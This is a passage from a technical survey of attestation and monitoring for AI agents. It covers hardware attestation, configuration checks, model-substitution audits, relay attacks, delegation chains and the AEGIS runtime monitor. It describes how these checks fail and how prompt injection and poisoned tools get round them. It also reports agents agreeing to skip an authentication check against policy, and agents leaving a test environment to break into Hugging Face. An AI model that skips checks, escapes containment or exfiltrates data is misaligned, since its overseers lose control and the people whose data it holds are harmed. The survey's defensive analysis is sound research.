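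Attestation added 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model, 1.6 seconds for the agent, and about 0.2 seconds for the input and output. If the steps run one after another, the first request waits:

`8.3 + 15.6 + 1.6 + 0.2 = 25.7 seconds`

If the first three results are stored, later requests would be delayed by about 0.2 seconds, which is short for a pull request that took an assistant ten minutes to prepare. However, the stored model hash shows only what the weights were when it was computed, so relying on it means trusting the managing software to have kept them unchanged since.

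Bodea and colleagues also ran the agents on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. Each turn took 7% longer on average than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, both of which used the GPU without its confidential mode. These figures do not include the time spent calculating measurements.

More seriously, the prototype doesn't yet have the privilege levels that separate the agents from the managing software, and the tests ran without the measured start-up. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate measurement that switching between levels would add at most 0.03% to the time for a task. This supports their claim about speed but doesn't show whether a hostile agent could escape. They also checked the attestation protocol with Tamarin, an automated proof tool. In the mathematical model, a user who accepts a report can be sure that a genuine Omega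 instance computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works, and it doesn't cover the prototype's code.

### Checking the configuration without hardware

Measuring an agent from the chip upward takes special servers and considerable engineering. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) start from the agent's configuration instead. They want to let one organization check what another's agent is running before it answers a request.

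Each organization runs a certificate authority for its own agents. It writes the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the system prompt into the agent's identity token. Every request then carries a signed report of what the agent is running now, and the receiving organization compares the report with the token. The code-hosting service could then detect that the hosted assistant had switched models while keeping the same key and certificate. The released software uses the IETF's Entity Attestation Token format for this comparison.

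The checks are fairly shallow. For tools, the prototype compares the names of the code module and the function, so a poisoned tool that kept both names would presumably pass. The test agents used models such as GPT-4o-mini, which run on their makers' servers, so the prototype could hardly have checked the model by hashing its weights. The prompt check is the strongest of the three because it hashes the actual text.

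Nguyen and Husain tested ATI in a simulation of eight organizations, all running in one process on one computer. They wrote 14 attack cases and ran each one 75 times, three times for every combination of five wordings and five models. Five language models, four of which were also among the tested models, judged by majority vote whether each attack had been stopped. With every blocking check enabled, the share of stopped attacks rose from 43% to 84%.

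The configuration checks accounted for three of the cases:

| Attack | Stopped without ATI's defences | Stopped with the configuration checks |
|---|---|---|
| Another model replaces the approved one | 0% | 100% |
| A poisoned tool replaces the approved one | 79% | 100% |
| Someone changes the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Hidden instructions in the data (prompt injection) | 51% | 52% |

The first row is the most informative because the substitute model did its job normally, and only a comparison with the approved configuration revealed the swap. The gain for poisoned tools is less certain, because results for attacks that no check addressed also moved by 10 to 25 points between runs. Results for prompt injection hardly changed, as expected.

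The experiment was also narrower than the design. In the simulation, the receiving side checked the agent that was about to answer, using ordinary comparisons rather than signed reports. The released package includes a signed check of the caller's configuration, but Nguyen and Husain took their results from the simulation. Their numbers therefore give little evidence about how well one organization can detect changes inside another.

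None of ATI's checks relies on hardware. The computer that hosts the calling agent produces the report, and Nguyen and Husain state that ATI can't detect a false report from a compromised host. An operator could deceive the code-hosting service by running any model and reporting the approved one. ATI's comparison took about 0.2 microseconds without the prompt hash, while Omega took 15.6 seconds to attest the model because it measured the model's data.

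ATI would suit organizations that trust each other's administrators and worry about mistakes or a partly compromised agent. The maintainers in the pull request example may never have heard of the operator, and ATI gives them the operator's claims in a structured form but no independent evidence that those claims are true.

### TRACE, a common record of what ran

Omega and ATI produce evidence in different ways, but a service that deals with many operators would prefer one format. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt to provide one. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing for AI, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that OPAQUE had contributed TRACE to the foundation.

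*TRACE v0.1*, the project's page on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, includes an example record for an agent that processes payments. The record is an Entity Attestation Token with fields from several other standards. The last column below shows whether a machine can measure each claim or someone merely asserts it, the same test used earlier for token claims.

| Field | Content in the example | Related standard | What supports it |
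|---|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The agent's name | SPIFFE, which names running software | The issuer of the name |
| `model` | Provider, name, version, hash of the weights | AIBOM, a list of a model's components | A measurement if the weights are on the machine, otherwise an assertion |
| `runtime` | AMD SEV-SNP and a measurement | RATS, the IETF's attestation architecture | The processor's signature |
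| `policy` | Hash and version of the rules, and whether they are enforced | None listed | The measured software that enforces them |
| `data_class` | "confidential" | None listed | Whoever labelled the data |
| `tool_transcript` | Hash of the tool calls and their number, three | MCP and A2A, protocols for tools and other agents | The measured software that handled the calls |
| `build_provenance` | Which system built the software, and a hash | SLSA, for the origin of software builds | The build system |
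| `appraisal` | The verifier's result, "affirming" | EAR, a format for such results | The verifier |
| `transparency` | A link to an entry in a public log | SCITT, for logs that only grow | The operator of the log |
| `cnf` | A public key | EAT | The signature, if the hardware evidence includes the key |

The record also has a format identifier and an issue time. It covers more of the agent than a bare hardware report does because it includes the policy and the tool calls along with the hardware's measurement. The tool transcript would be especially useful for the pull request, since a maintainer who later had the full list of calls could hash it and compare the result with the record to detect an altered list.

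PyPI describes each field as independently verifiable. That may be true of the signatures and hashes, but a reader of the record can't verify from the processor's signature that the data was confidential. The model field has a similar problem. The example names one of Anthropic's Claude models and gives a hash of its weights, but a payments company's virtual machine would not normally hold those weights, so the hash would have to come from Anthropic or whoever runs the model.

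The example has no separate field for the system prompt, although the policy bundle or the build could contain it. It has no nonce either, so a service would have to judge freshness from the issue time. (In the example that time falls in June 2025, a year before the log entry it links to, so a strict service would reject the project's own sample.)

A companion program called cMCP produces TRACE records. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way for agents to call tools, and cMCP sits between the agent and the tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, cMCP checks each call inside the trusted execution environment and can allow it, block it or remove part of it. Before it handles any calls, it puts a hash of its policy in the hardware's attestation. PyPI's *cMCP* says the reason is that a record marked "allowed" doesn't show that the checker was intact if the check ran in ordinary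 software. In an IETF draft, Sokolov makes the same point about signed action records, where a signature proves which key produced a record but not what software held the key.

In OPAQUE's announcement (2026), its chief executive goes further, saying the format lets people prove what models and agents "actually did". The company cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A TRACE record could have shown which policy a gateway was enforcing at the time. But the agents got out by an unexpected path, and the record doesn't include traffic that goes around the gateway. Omega's design addresses this by making the gateway the agents' only connection. A service reading a TRACE record would need to know whether the operator had done the same.

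TRACE's library had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, according to the Linux Foundation, and OPAQUE puts the number slightly above 135,000. PyPI counts downloaded files, not users or running systems. A single automated test that installs the library every night adds about 70 downloads in ten weeks. People can also try the software without a confidential virtual machine. The instructions in *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* take a newcomer through a blocked tool call and a signed receipt in about ten minutes on an ordinary laptop. The resulting record shows the format but isn't backed by hardware attestation.

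Neither announcement says how many organizations use TRACE in production. The version on PyPI in June was a developer preview with a warning about breaking changes. At the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), where OPAQUE introduced TRACE, one speaker's slides said that no standard yet existed for hardware-backed proof of what agent code is running. TRACE is a proposal for such a standard. The download figures show that people are curious about it, but not that they have adopted it.

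### Tools that arrive after launch

A launch measurement suits an agent whose tools don't change during a session. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a pattern in which the operator fixes the agent's functions, interfaces and plug-ins at launch for the whole session. In principle, the launch measurement can then include all of them. The code-hosting service would need only one report to learn which tools the assistant has and that it has no others.

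Coding assistants rarely work that way. The hosted assistant may start with a compiler and a test runner, then read the project and find that it needs a formatter. Suppose it uses the toy register rule from the first worked example, and its register holds 90 after launch. If the formatter's measurement is 26, loading it changes the register:

`H(90 || 26) = 9026 mod 97 = 05`

If the service accepted evidence with the value 90 at 10:00 and the assistant loaded the formatter at 10:05, the service would still be relying on 90 when the pull request arrived at 10:20. It could detect the formatter only by requesting new evidence and the accompanying log. If the managing software doesn't measure new tools, the register stays at 90 and new evidence won't show the formatter either.

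Kurtz and Krawiecka say that nobody has deployed a solution to this loading problem for agents. The measured harness could refuse every tool that wasn't present at launch, which is simple but would make the assistant much less useful. It could instead check each new tool against a signed list, record the tool's hash before loading it, and discard the assistant's old attestation result. The service would then have to appraise the assistant again. Judging by Omega's figures, this need not take long if only the new part has to be measured. A third option is to run unlisted tools in a separate virtual machine that doesn't have the assistant's keys, and treat their output as untrusted.

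Ordinary code, not the language model, has to decide whether the assistant's new formatter needs attestation. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other. In one run, the agents agreed to skip the check in one direction, against their stated policy. If the assistant could decide whether to require attestation, persuasive text in a project file might similarly lead it to skip the check.

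The list can't cover the small scripts that a coding assistant writes and runs, because nobody can publish a script's hash before the script exists. The harness can record the hash for a later investigation, but the service can't use it to decide whether the script is safe. For a tool on another company's server, the assistant's machine can measure the description it received, but the code behind that description may change without notice, and checking that code would require evidence from the other server.

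Even a complete list of measured tools does not solve what Kurtz and Krawiecka call the composition problem. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends messages may each be genuine and harmless, but together they can send a private file to a stranger. Kurtz and Krawiecka add that attesting the code also attests the behaviour only for a fixed program, not for an agent that chooses its path as it runs.

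MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, is working with two companies and the University of Kansas on the related problem of software that changes after launch. In published drafts on continuous attestation for confidential computing, MITRE argues that current methods support trust in a workload as it was loaded, but that trust in the running system remains poorly understood. Repeated checks of the operating system would help detect a compromise between 10:00 and 10:20, but would not determine whether the formatter belongs in the agent class.

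### The hardware as an assumption

All of this assumes that the processor protects its keys and the virtual machine's memory. Bodea and colleagues state this assumption and exclude physical attacks and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from effects such as timing. In 2025, researchers showed that the assumption can fail in a way that matters for attestation.

In October of that year, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device called an interposer between a server's memory and its motherboard and observed the encrypted data passing through. The attack required physical access to the server and administrator control of its operating system. The researchers obtained attestation signing keys from Intel machines with current updates. On AMD machines, they recovered keys belonging to software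 inside a confidential virtual machine. Shortly before, some of the same researchers had published WireTap, an attack on an older kind of memory that yielded an attestation key for SGX, Intel's earlier technology for isolating single programs.

A small company or a determined individual can afford the equipment. The Agentic AI Foundation mentions an interposer for DDR5, the current type of server memory, that costs less than $1,000. The foundation concludes that verifiable evidence reduces the number of parties one has to trust, but not to zero.

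A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen access token. An attacker who has the key can sign a report for a virtual machine that doesn't exist and fill in the approved launch hash, the hash of a real GPU's report and a public key of the attacker's choice. The signature and measurements would pass verification, so a key broker would release its secrets to the attacker. A script could then open pull requests as the hosted assistant until someone discovered the theft and the chip maker revoked the key.

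Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no mitigation. Customers who rent servers from a large cloud company can accept that position more easily, because they mainly fear a compromised hypervisor or a curious administrator, and the company's guards and locked cages make it hard to attach a device to a running server.

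The code-hosting service is in a weaker position, because the operator it doubts may own the server. An operator who wants to pass off a modified assistant as genuine can buy a suitable machine and attack it in private for as long as necessary. A valid report from an unknown location should therefore count for less than one from a processor that a cloud company confirms is in its own data centre. The service could ask for that confirmation, but it would then have to trust the cloud company's staff and physical security as well as the chip.

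## Joining the checks: remote models, other agents and what the agent does next

The processor's report describes a single machine, even if a cloud company confirms that the processor is in its own data centre. But the code-hosting service wants to conclude that the named assistant, using the named model, opened this pull request while doing the job its user gave it. That conclusion depends on six premises, any of which can be false even if the other five are true.

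| Premise | How it can fail while the others hold |
|---|---|
| The machine is genuine and protects what runs on it | The operator reads the memory of a server that runs exactly the approved software |
| It runs the named harness | A genuine server runs a fork that lacks the approval step but happens to behave well |
| The named model answers | The genuine harness requests one model, and the provider answers with a cheaper one |
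| The connection ends in that machine | A script forwards the service's challenge to a genuine machine and passes back the evidence |
| Every other agent and tool server passes its own check | The genuine assistant hands the testing to a modified copy of another agent |
| The action follows from the job | Genuine software obeys a hostile sentence in a project file |

Because the conclusion needs all six, small doubts add up. If the service were 95% sure of each premise and the failures were independent, it could be only about 74% sure of the conclusion:

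`0.95^6 ≈ 0.74`

Real failures aren't independent, because an attacker picks whichever premise is easiest to break. Measurements by a chip or processor support the claims about the machine and the harness much more strongly than they support the other four.

### Which model answered

When the model runs remotely, the developer's laptop has no weights to measure. The laptop's evidence could show at most that the harness requested a particular model and checked the certificate of the server that replied.

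The server might belong to the model's maker, to another company that hosts the model, or to a relay, which resells access to many models through one interface. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a provider could serve instead of the advertised model: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed (quantized) copy, a fine-tuned variant or a model from another family. A provider may do this by mistake or to save money.

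Customers can study a provider's replies to test whether it has substituted another model. TokenRhythm Technologies developed *API-TAIL* (2026) to test for providers that answer only some requests with a cheaper model. Such testing is difficult because honest providers also differ from each other in their settings for randomness, repetition and default prompts. However, these settings shift all of a provider's replies together, while a substitute model produces individual replies that stand out.

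The test needs a local copy of the advertised model. The auditor runs each reply through that copy and measures how surprising its words are, given the probabilities the model assigned to them:

`z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation`

If a reply's expected total surprise under the model is 40, with a standard deviation of 5, and the actual total is 60, then z is 4. The auditor first finds the single temperature at which the batch's z scores sum closest to zero, which accounts for most of the legitimate differences. They then count the replies with a z above 3 and compare that count with a threshold derived from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

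The researchers tried the test on 26 endpoints, run by various providers, that they had reason to consider honest. With 200 requests per audit, it wrongly flagged an honest endpoint at most 6.9% of the time. They then built dishonest endpoints by mixing in replies from other models. The table shows how often the test caught an endpoint when 10% of its replies were substituted.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
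|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, hosted by another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
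| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

These are good results for an audit that cost less than 16 cents in API calls, but the second row shows a serious gap. With the longer answers, the test almost never caught the previous release of the same model when it came from the developer's own platform. Doubling the number of requests didn't help, and at a substitution rate of 25% the test still caught only 7%. The same release from another provider was much easier to detect, so the result depends on both the substitute model and how it is served.

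A company that sells a proprietary model won't give auditors a local copy. The method in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needs only an endpoint trusted to serve the real model. It asks both that endpoint and the suspect relay questions with a few possible answers, such as picking a letter, number or colour. Language models give some answers more often than others, and the most frequent answers differ between models.

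For each question, the auditor calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two endpoints behaved alike. The combined result depends mostly on the smallest p-values. If the questions are weighted equally, one p-value of 0.001 and four of 0.5 combine to about 0.005, so one question can be enough to detect a difference between the endpoints.

Miao and colleagues tested 240 pairs, with each of 16 models posing as each of the other 15. They report high detection rates using five questions and 250 requests to the relay, at an estimated cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. At their chosen significance level, an honest relay would fail about one audit in 20, so a customer testing weekly could expect two or three false alarms a year. A small change to the settings can also make the test reject a relay that serves the right model.

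A dishonest relay could look for the test questions and send only those to the real model. Fifty requests for a random colour would stand out in a coding assistant's usual traffic. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that their test assesses behaviour, not weights.

The researchers in both studies made the substitutions themselves, so the results measure how well the tests work, not how often providers cheat. Miao and colleagues cite other researchers who found unofficial resellers making deceptive claims about models. Even a perfect audit would give the code-hosting service only statistical information about a provider. If a provider substitutes another model for one answer in ten, an audit can detect that the provider does this, but it can't identify which model wrote this pull request.

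Attested inference would give each answer a signed statement, like Tsyrulnikov's receipt, that links a hash of the weights to the prompt and the reply. The assistant's harness could attach this statement to its own evidence. A provider could no longer save money by using a cheaper model for one answer in ten, because those answers would lack a valid statement.

The statement has to come from the machine that runs the weights, including its graphics processor. Otherwise a provider could attest to a front-end server that forwards the prompts elsewhere. Someone must also publish which hash belongs to which model. For an open model, anyone can download the weights and check the hash. For a proprietary model, outsiders have only the provider's word, but they could still detect a silent replacement if the hash changed without an announcement. Each quantized copy would need its own published hash,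 although *API-TAIL* counts some of these copies as honest.

Persuading providers to sign statements that could embarrass them may be a bigger obstacle than the slowdown from trusted execution environments. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of research on these environments for agents, cites a benchmark in which servers with Intel's TDX and Nvidia's H100 lost 4–8% of their throughput when the protection was on. The loss was smaller with larger batches of requests.

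### Where the connection ends

Suppose the hosted assistant and its model both pass every check. A script that has nothing to do with either can still borrow their evidence:

1. The script connects to the code-hosting service and claims to be the hosted assistant.
2. The service sends the script a nonce.
3. The script forwards the nonce to a server that runs the genuine assistant.
4. The server signs the nonce together with its measurements.
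5. The script passes the result back, and the service finds a valid signature, the right measurements and a fresh nonce.

The nonce stops the script from using old evidence, but the script can still use somebody else's evidence. Apple's fraud metric counts keys to detect a version of this trick, but the code-hosting service would prefer to prevent it.

To do so, the signed report must include something that belongs to one particular connection. When two computers open an encrypted connection with TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, they agree on fresh secret keys. Both can then derive a value that no other connection shares. The server can combine that value with the nonce:

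`report data = H(nonce || session value)`

With the toy hash from the start-up example, suppose the nonce is 31. The script's connection to the service has the session value 27, so the service expects `3127 mod 97 = 23`. The genuine server's connection to the script has the session value 64, so the server signs `3164 mod 97 = 60`. The values don't match, so the service refuses. The check works only if the measured software reads the session value from its own connection. If the server would sign any value a caller supplied, the script could send it 27 to sign.

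*TEE Anchor* (2026) similarly distinguishes weak designs, which bind the evidence only to a nonce, from robust ones, which bind it to session data such as the server's certificate. In a robust design, the script would also need the certificate's private key. A physical attack on the server could reveal that key, so *TEE Anchor* adds an organization's statement that the machine belongs to it. A cloud company could give a similar confirmation about its own data centre, and in either case the service would have to trust the organization making the statement.

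An attacker can also intercept the assistant's connection to a protected model. The assistant sends private source code intended for the attested server, but the connection ends at the attacker's machine, which reads the code and forwards it to the real server. Nobody notices because the answers are correct. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this an endpoint-substitution relay in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. Their system, TLSLatch, attests that the server's temporary key for the connection originated inside the protected virtual machine, and it holds back outgoing data until that check succeeds. It needs no changes to the application or its certificates, which matters for companies that can't rewrite their model servers.

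Borrowing can also happen within one attestation system, if one component talks to the verifier and another produces the evidence. *PRA-TLS* (2026) uses two protected programs that derive the same secret key only if they run on the same machine. One encrypts the nonce and the other decrypts it. If an attacker has forwarded the request to a different machine, the keys differ and the decryption fails.

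In practice, the encrypted connection often ends before it reaches the code-hosting service. Many websites let another company filter their traffic, and that company's servers decrypt each request before passing it on. The session value then belongs to the connection with the filtering company, so the service has to trust that company to compare the values or to forward them accurately.

### Valid evidence for the wrong purpose

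A connection that ends in the right machine can still carry the wrong authority. The assistant might hold a valid grant for the company's test project and present it to the production project. *A Core Acceptance Profile for Session-Bound Agent Identity* (Okutomi, 2026) calls this "context diversion", meaning that a service accepts genuine cryptographic material for a different service, customer, agent, task or level of authority than it intended.

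Okutomi's remedy is that the checking service may accept an agent only if the grant, the proof of possession of a key, the live connection, the checks for freshness and replay, any required attestation and the service's own policy all describe the same interaction. The draft lists seven things to compare, and the examples below apply them to the hosted assistant.

| What the service compares | Example of a failure |
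|---|---|
| The live connection | The proof belongs to the assistant's connection with a package registry |
| The platform | The evidence is stale, or comes from a type of machine the service doesn't trust |
| The link between evidence and connection | A script has borrowed a genuine machine's evidence |
| The service and customer | A grant for the test project reaches the production project |
| The agent | Another program on the same machine passes as the assistant |
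| The task | The assistant uses yesterday's grant for a bug fix to change today's release |
| The permission | The grant allows a pull request, and the service lets the assistant merge it |

The draft separates values that the service expects from values it observes. If a request contains "customer: Acme", the service has observed a claim about the customer. It mustn't use that claim to decide which customer to expect, because the expected and observed values would then always match. The expected value has to come from the service's own records or from a source it already trusts.

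Okutomi also separates three keys: one for the endpoint of the encrypted connection, one that proves the agent is present, and one that signs grants. A service that confuses them could accept a server's certificate as proof of which agent is running there, or let an agent sign its own permissions.

The rule is sound, but it assumes that somebody tells the service which task the user gave the assistant. The draft treats a dishonest issuer of grants as out of scope. It also leaves message formats to further documents, makes attestation optional, and requires a separate specification for connections that end at a gateway. The draft is an individual submission to the IETF, posted in July 2026 and due to expire on 3 January 2027.

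### When other agents do part of the work

Suppose a user asks an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among other agents, to fix a bug. The orchestrator writes the fix and asks a specialist agent to test it. The specialist sends the code to a tool server, which runs the tests and reports that they all passed. The orchestrator quotes that report in the pull request. The user has checked only the orchestrator and wants to know whether to believe the test results.

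Forough and colleagues describe passing trust along a chain as an open problem. Most attestation frameworks are built for one verifier and one attester, and no current hardware supports such a chain. Even if the orchestrator has checked the specialist and the specialist has checked the tool server, the survey says the user's trust in the tool server still depends on what the claims mean, how the parties delegate, and whether anyone in the middle had the authority to attest on another's behalf.

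The claims must mean something definite to the user. "The specialist passed" is of little use if the orchestrator accepts every version and the user would accept only recent ones. The user can get round this by learning the policy from the orchestrator's measured code. If the code refuses results from any specialist that fails the policy, then a result that arrives implies a specialist that passed. The same reasoning has to apply one step further on:

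`user checks orchestrator's code → code enforces a policy on the specialist → that policy requires code that checks the tool server`

As with newly loaded tools, ordinary code has to make these decisions, because a language model might agree to skip a check.

The user must also have allowed the orchestrator to involve other agents. A developer might let an orchestrator read private code but not want it to share that code with a specialist at another company. Each grant should therefore state whether the recipient can pass it on and to what kind of agent, as well as being no wider than the grant before it. The right to pass on work also differs from the right to vouch for somebody else's software, and the user may want an orchestrator to have only the right to pass on work.

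Freshness gets worse with each hop if the parties pass along summaries. Suppose everyone accepts a check that is up to ten minutes old. The user relies on a ten-minute-old statement from the orchestrator, which relied on a ten-minute-old statement from the specialist about a check of the tool server that was then ten minutes old:

`10 + 10 + 10 = 30 minutes`

The summary should therefore give the age of the oldest check. Forough and colleagues add that fresh evidence doesn't guarantee a current state. An operator could restore a specialist's virtual machine from an old snapshot, and the specialist would pass attestation while working from outdated memory, perhaps from before the user cancelled its grant.

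Notice of a revocation has to pass along the same path. If the tool server's developer withdraws a faulty build, the specialist may find out at once while the orchestrator continues to rely on a stored result. Either each party has to check for revocation before it uses a result, or results have to expire quickly enough that the delay is tolerable.

Finally, the checks must be tied to the test report that the user receives. Otherwise, an orchestrator could check the specialist properly and then attach a different report. To prevent this, the tool server should sign the results together with a hash of the code it tested, and each later party should sign what it received and what it passed on.

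The user could avoid most of this reasoning by checking every machine directly. This is feasible with three machines, but an orchestrator with five specialists, each using four tool servers, would mean checking `1 + 5 + 20 = 26` machines. The user would need reference values for all of them, and the companies involved would have to reveal whom they work with. Forough and colleagues say nobody has proposed a complete method that covers integrity, provenance, freshness, revocation and the scope of each grant and is still efficient to verify.

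According to the survey, neither MCP nor A2A, the protocol agents use to contact each other, includes attestation. An MCP server can claim any permissions, and text from several servers enters the model's input with no reliable record of its source. In an analysis of 847 attack scenarios that Forough and colleagues cite, prompt injection succeeded 23–41% more often with MCP than with equivalent non-MCP connections. An extension called AttestMCP adds signed capabilities and authenticated messages, but a client still has no standard way to check what code the tool server runs.

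### InterSAGE and mutual attestation

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a fuller system for agents from different organizations. A global registry signs an identity card for each agent, which contains the agent's public key and the most it may ever do. The registry first checks the developer, a hash of the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent will run. A trusted component called the kernel (here a key-holding service, not an operating system's core) keeps the agent's private key. Two agents then attest to each other like this:

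1. The orchestrator's kernel looks up both identity cards and checks that the registry signed them and hasn't revoked them.
2. It creates a nonce, signs it and sends both to the specialist's kernel.
3. The specialist's kernel checks the signature, then creates and signs a nonce of its own and sends both back.
4. The orchestrator's kernel checks that signature.
5. Each kernel issues a session token that is limited to what both agents may do and what the specialist's own policy allows.

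The last step limits the session to permissions that both agents hold, so neither agent gains a permission by talking to the other. This may be stricter than users want. If the orchestrator may read code and open pull requests, and the specialist may read code and run tests, the only permission they share is reading code. The specialist couldn't run tests in that session unless somebody also gave the orchestrator that permission.

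InterSAGE handles the right to delegate well. When an agent creates a child agent, the child's permissions must be a subset of the parent's, its card can't outlast the parent's, and the delegation chain has a maximum length. Revoking an agent's card also revokes the cards of all its descendants, provided that everyone consults the registry or receives its notices promptly.

It does less for the other conditions. The registry checks the code's hash when it issues the card, and the exchange between agents contains no fresh measurement. An operator who changed the specialist's code the next day could keep using the card until someone revoked it. The exchange shows that each side holds a registered key, so it is closer to mutual authentication than to mutual attestation, the term Zou and colleagues use. Deployments can add trusted execution environments, but the basic protocol doesn't require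 them.

Another weakness of the published exchange is that each kernel signs its own nonce. In an ordinary challenge, each party signs a nonce that the other party chose, which proves that the signature is new. Zou and colleagues argue that replay is impossible because nonces expire after 60 seconds and work only once. But the signature they describe covers neither a time nor a recipient, so an agent that has never seen a particular nonce couldn't tell that someone had recorded it earlier. The session's shared secret is a hash of the two nonces and the two signatures, all of which cross the network, so an eavesdropper could calculate it unless a separate encrypted connection protected the exchange.

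Later specifications could fix both problems. Zou and colleagues leave detailed proofs and performance tests to future papers. They also exclude from their scope prompt injection attacks in which the agent misuses permissions it legitimately holds.

### When approved tools are harmful together

An agent can leak a private file by combining two approved tools. For example, a coding assistant may be allowed to read files and open pull requests, but if it reads the deployment keys and puts them in a pull request to a public project, it has published them.

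Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that someone has to check whether an agent's combination of tools and data stays within the task that justified them, and that existing access management systems weren't designed to do this while an agent is running. Approving combinations in advance is impractical because ten tools can form more than 1,000 combinations, and the order of use also matters. For example, opening a pull request and then reading the keys is harmless as long as the assistant sends nothing afterwards.

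A harness can handle some of these cases by tracking data instead of listing combinations. It could mark the session as sensitive once the assistant opens a file of secrets, and then block every tool that sends data outside. As with a list of permitted endpoints, a measurement of the harness would be evidence that the rule was in force. But the rule would block legitimate work too, such as a developer's request to replace an expired key and open a pull request with the new configuration. Someone would have to approve an exception for that work to proceed, which would give the assistant both the secret and a way to send it outside.

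### Attesting to what the agent does

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks an agent's conduct while it works. AEGIS is designed for high-performance computing clusters, where a scheduler places many researchers' jobs on shared machines. It is meant to catch an agent that has valid credentials but follows hostile instructions, which checks of identity and permissions would not detect.

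AEGIS compares what the agent does with a profile of the job. The profile lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, and limits how much data it may send. A signature ties the profile to the job's number, so an attacker can't substitute a more permissive profile. On each machine, a monitor inside the Linux kernel records when the agent opens files, starts programs or makes connections. Every second, a collector signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier, which can have the scheduler slow, suspend or end the job.

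Li and colleagues tested the system on a 256-core server with four kinds of attack, running each three times. AEGIS detected all of them.

| Attack | What AEGIS noticed | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in a file on shared storage | A forbidden file and an unlisted network address | 68 bytes |
| Hostile text that another user's job left in a shared temporary folder | A breach of the network rules | 50 bytes |
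| A compromised tool that returns hidden instructions | Access to a sensitive file and an attempt to send data out | 519 bytes |
| Two agents, one of which stores data for the other to send | A forbidden file, and one agent reading what the other had written | 503 bytes |

Detection took a median of about half a second, because each attack began midway through a one-second interval. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. In a worst-case test, the monitor slowed opening files by 24% and reading them by 28%, though few real jobs consist only of file operations.

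The amounts in the last column are small, but any of them could include a private key for signatures, which is typically 32 bytes long. In separate controlled runs of the same attacks, the stolen data came to 68, 50, 519 and 521 bytes. These figures are close to those in the last column, which suggests that almost all the data had already left when AEGIS raised the alarm. The system could prevent a large theft that takes minutes, but not the theft of a password.

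In the controlled runs, four common alternatives did worse than AEGIS. Network filtering, file auditing and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four attacks, and a tool that analysed each agent separately caught none. The attack by two cooperating agents shows why AEGIS compares agents with each other. AEGIS raises an alarm if one agent writes to a location and another reads from it shortly afterwards. This partly addresses the problem of actions that are harmless alone but do damage together.

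However, the test covered few attacks, and the defences matched them closely. When Li and colleagues turned off one of the four specialized checks, AEGIS missed exactly the attack that check was for. A profile that only restricted file paths caught none of the four attacks. The results show that each check works, but not how AEGIS would handle an attack nobody had planned for. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but if those actions were independent and typical, a false-alarm rate of up to about 7% would still be consistent with that result.

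The profile also has to be right. Li and colleagues let users write it, choose a template or have a language model infer it from the task, and they recommend that a person review it when security is important. For the pull request, a suitable profile would let the assistant change the project's files, run its tests and contact the code-hosting service. That would stop the assistant from uploading deployment keys to a stranger's server, but not from adding a subtle security flaw to the code, since the profile has to let it edit those files.

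AEGIS also assumes an honest operating system and collector. That is reasonable in a cluster where the research centre runs the machines and reads the results, but a code-hosting service may not trust the operator whose machine signs the summaries. The service would need hardware evidence that the monitor was genuine and running.

### Tying action records to hardware

In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) proposes such a link for signed records of individual actions, called "action evidence packages". Because the agent's own software writes these records, Sokolov compares them to an aircraft crew's logbook and wants to add something like a sealed flight recorder.

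The method uses a TPM quote, which can include a small amount of data that the caller chooses. Sokolov combines a hash of the action's outcome with the verifier's nonce and puts the combined value there. The chip then signs this value together with the machine's measurements, including one for the model. TRACE records are meant to serve a similar purpose in the cloud.

Sokolov tried four cases:

| Case | Result |
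|---|---|
| The expected measurements and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different measurement in place of the model's | Contested |
| An old quote in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| A valid quote with a forged outcome | Rejected |

Whether someone authorized the action is a separate judgement, based on the record and the applicable policy. The most useful combination for an investigator is "authorized" with "contested", where the record looks correct but the hardware shows that the machine wasn't in the state its operator claimed.

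The experiment shows little more than that the parts can work together. Sokolov used a software imitation of a TPM, an invented action record and a simplified verifier. The model's measurement was a placeholder, not a hash of real weights. A working version would need real hardware, as well as software that measures the model before loading it.

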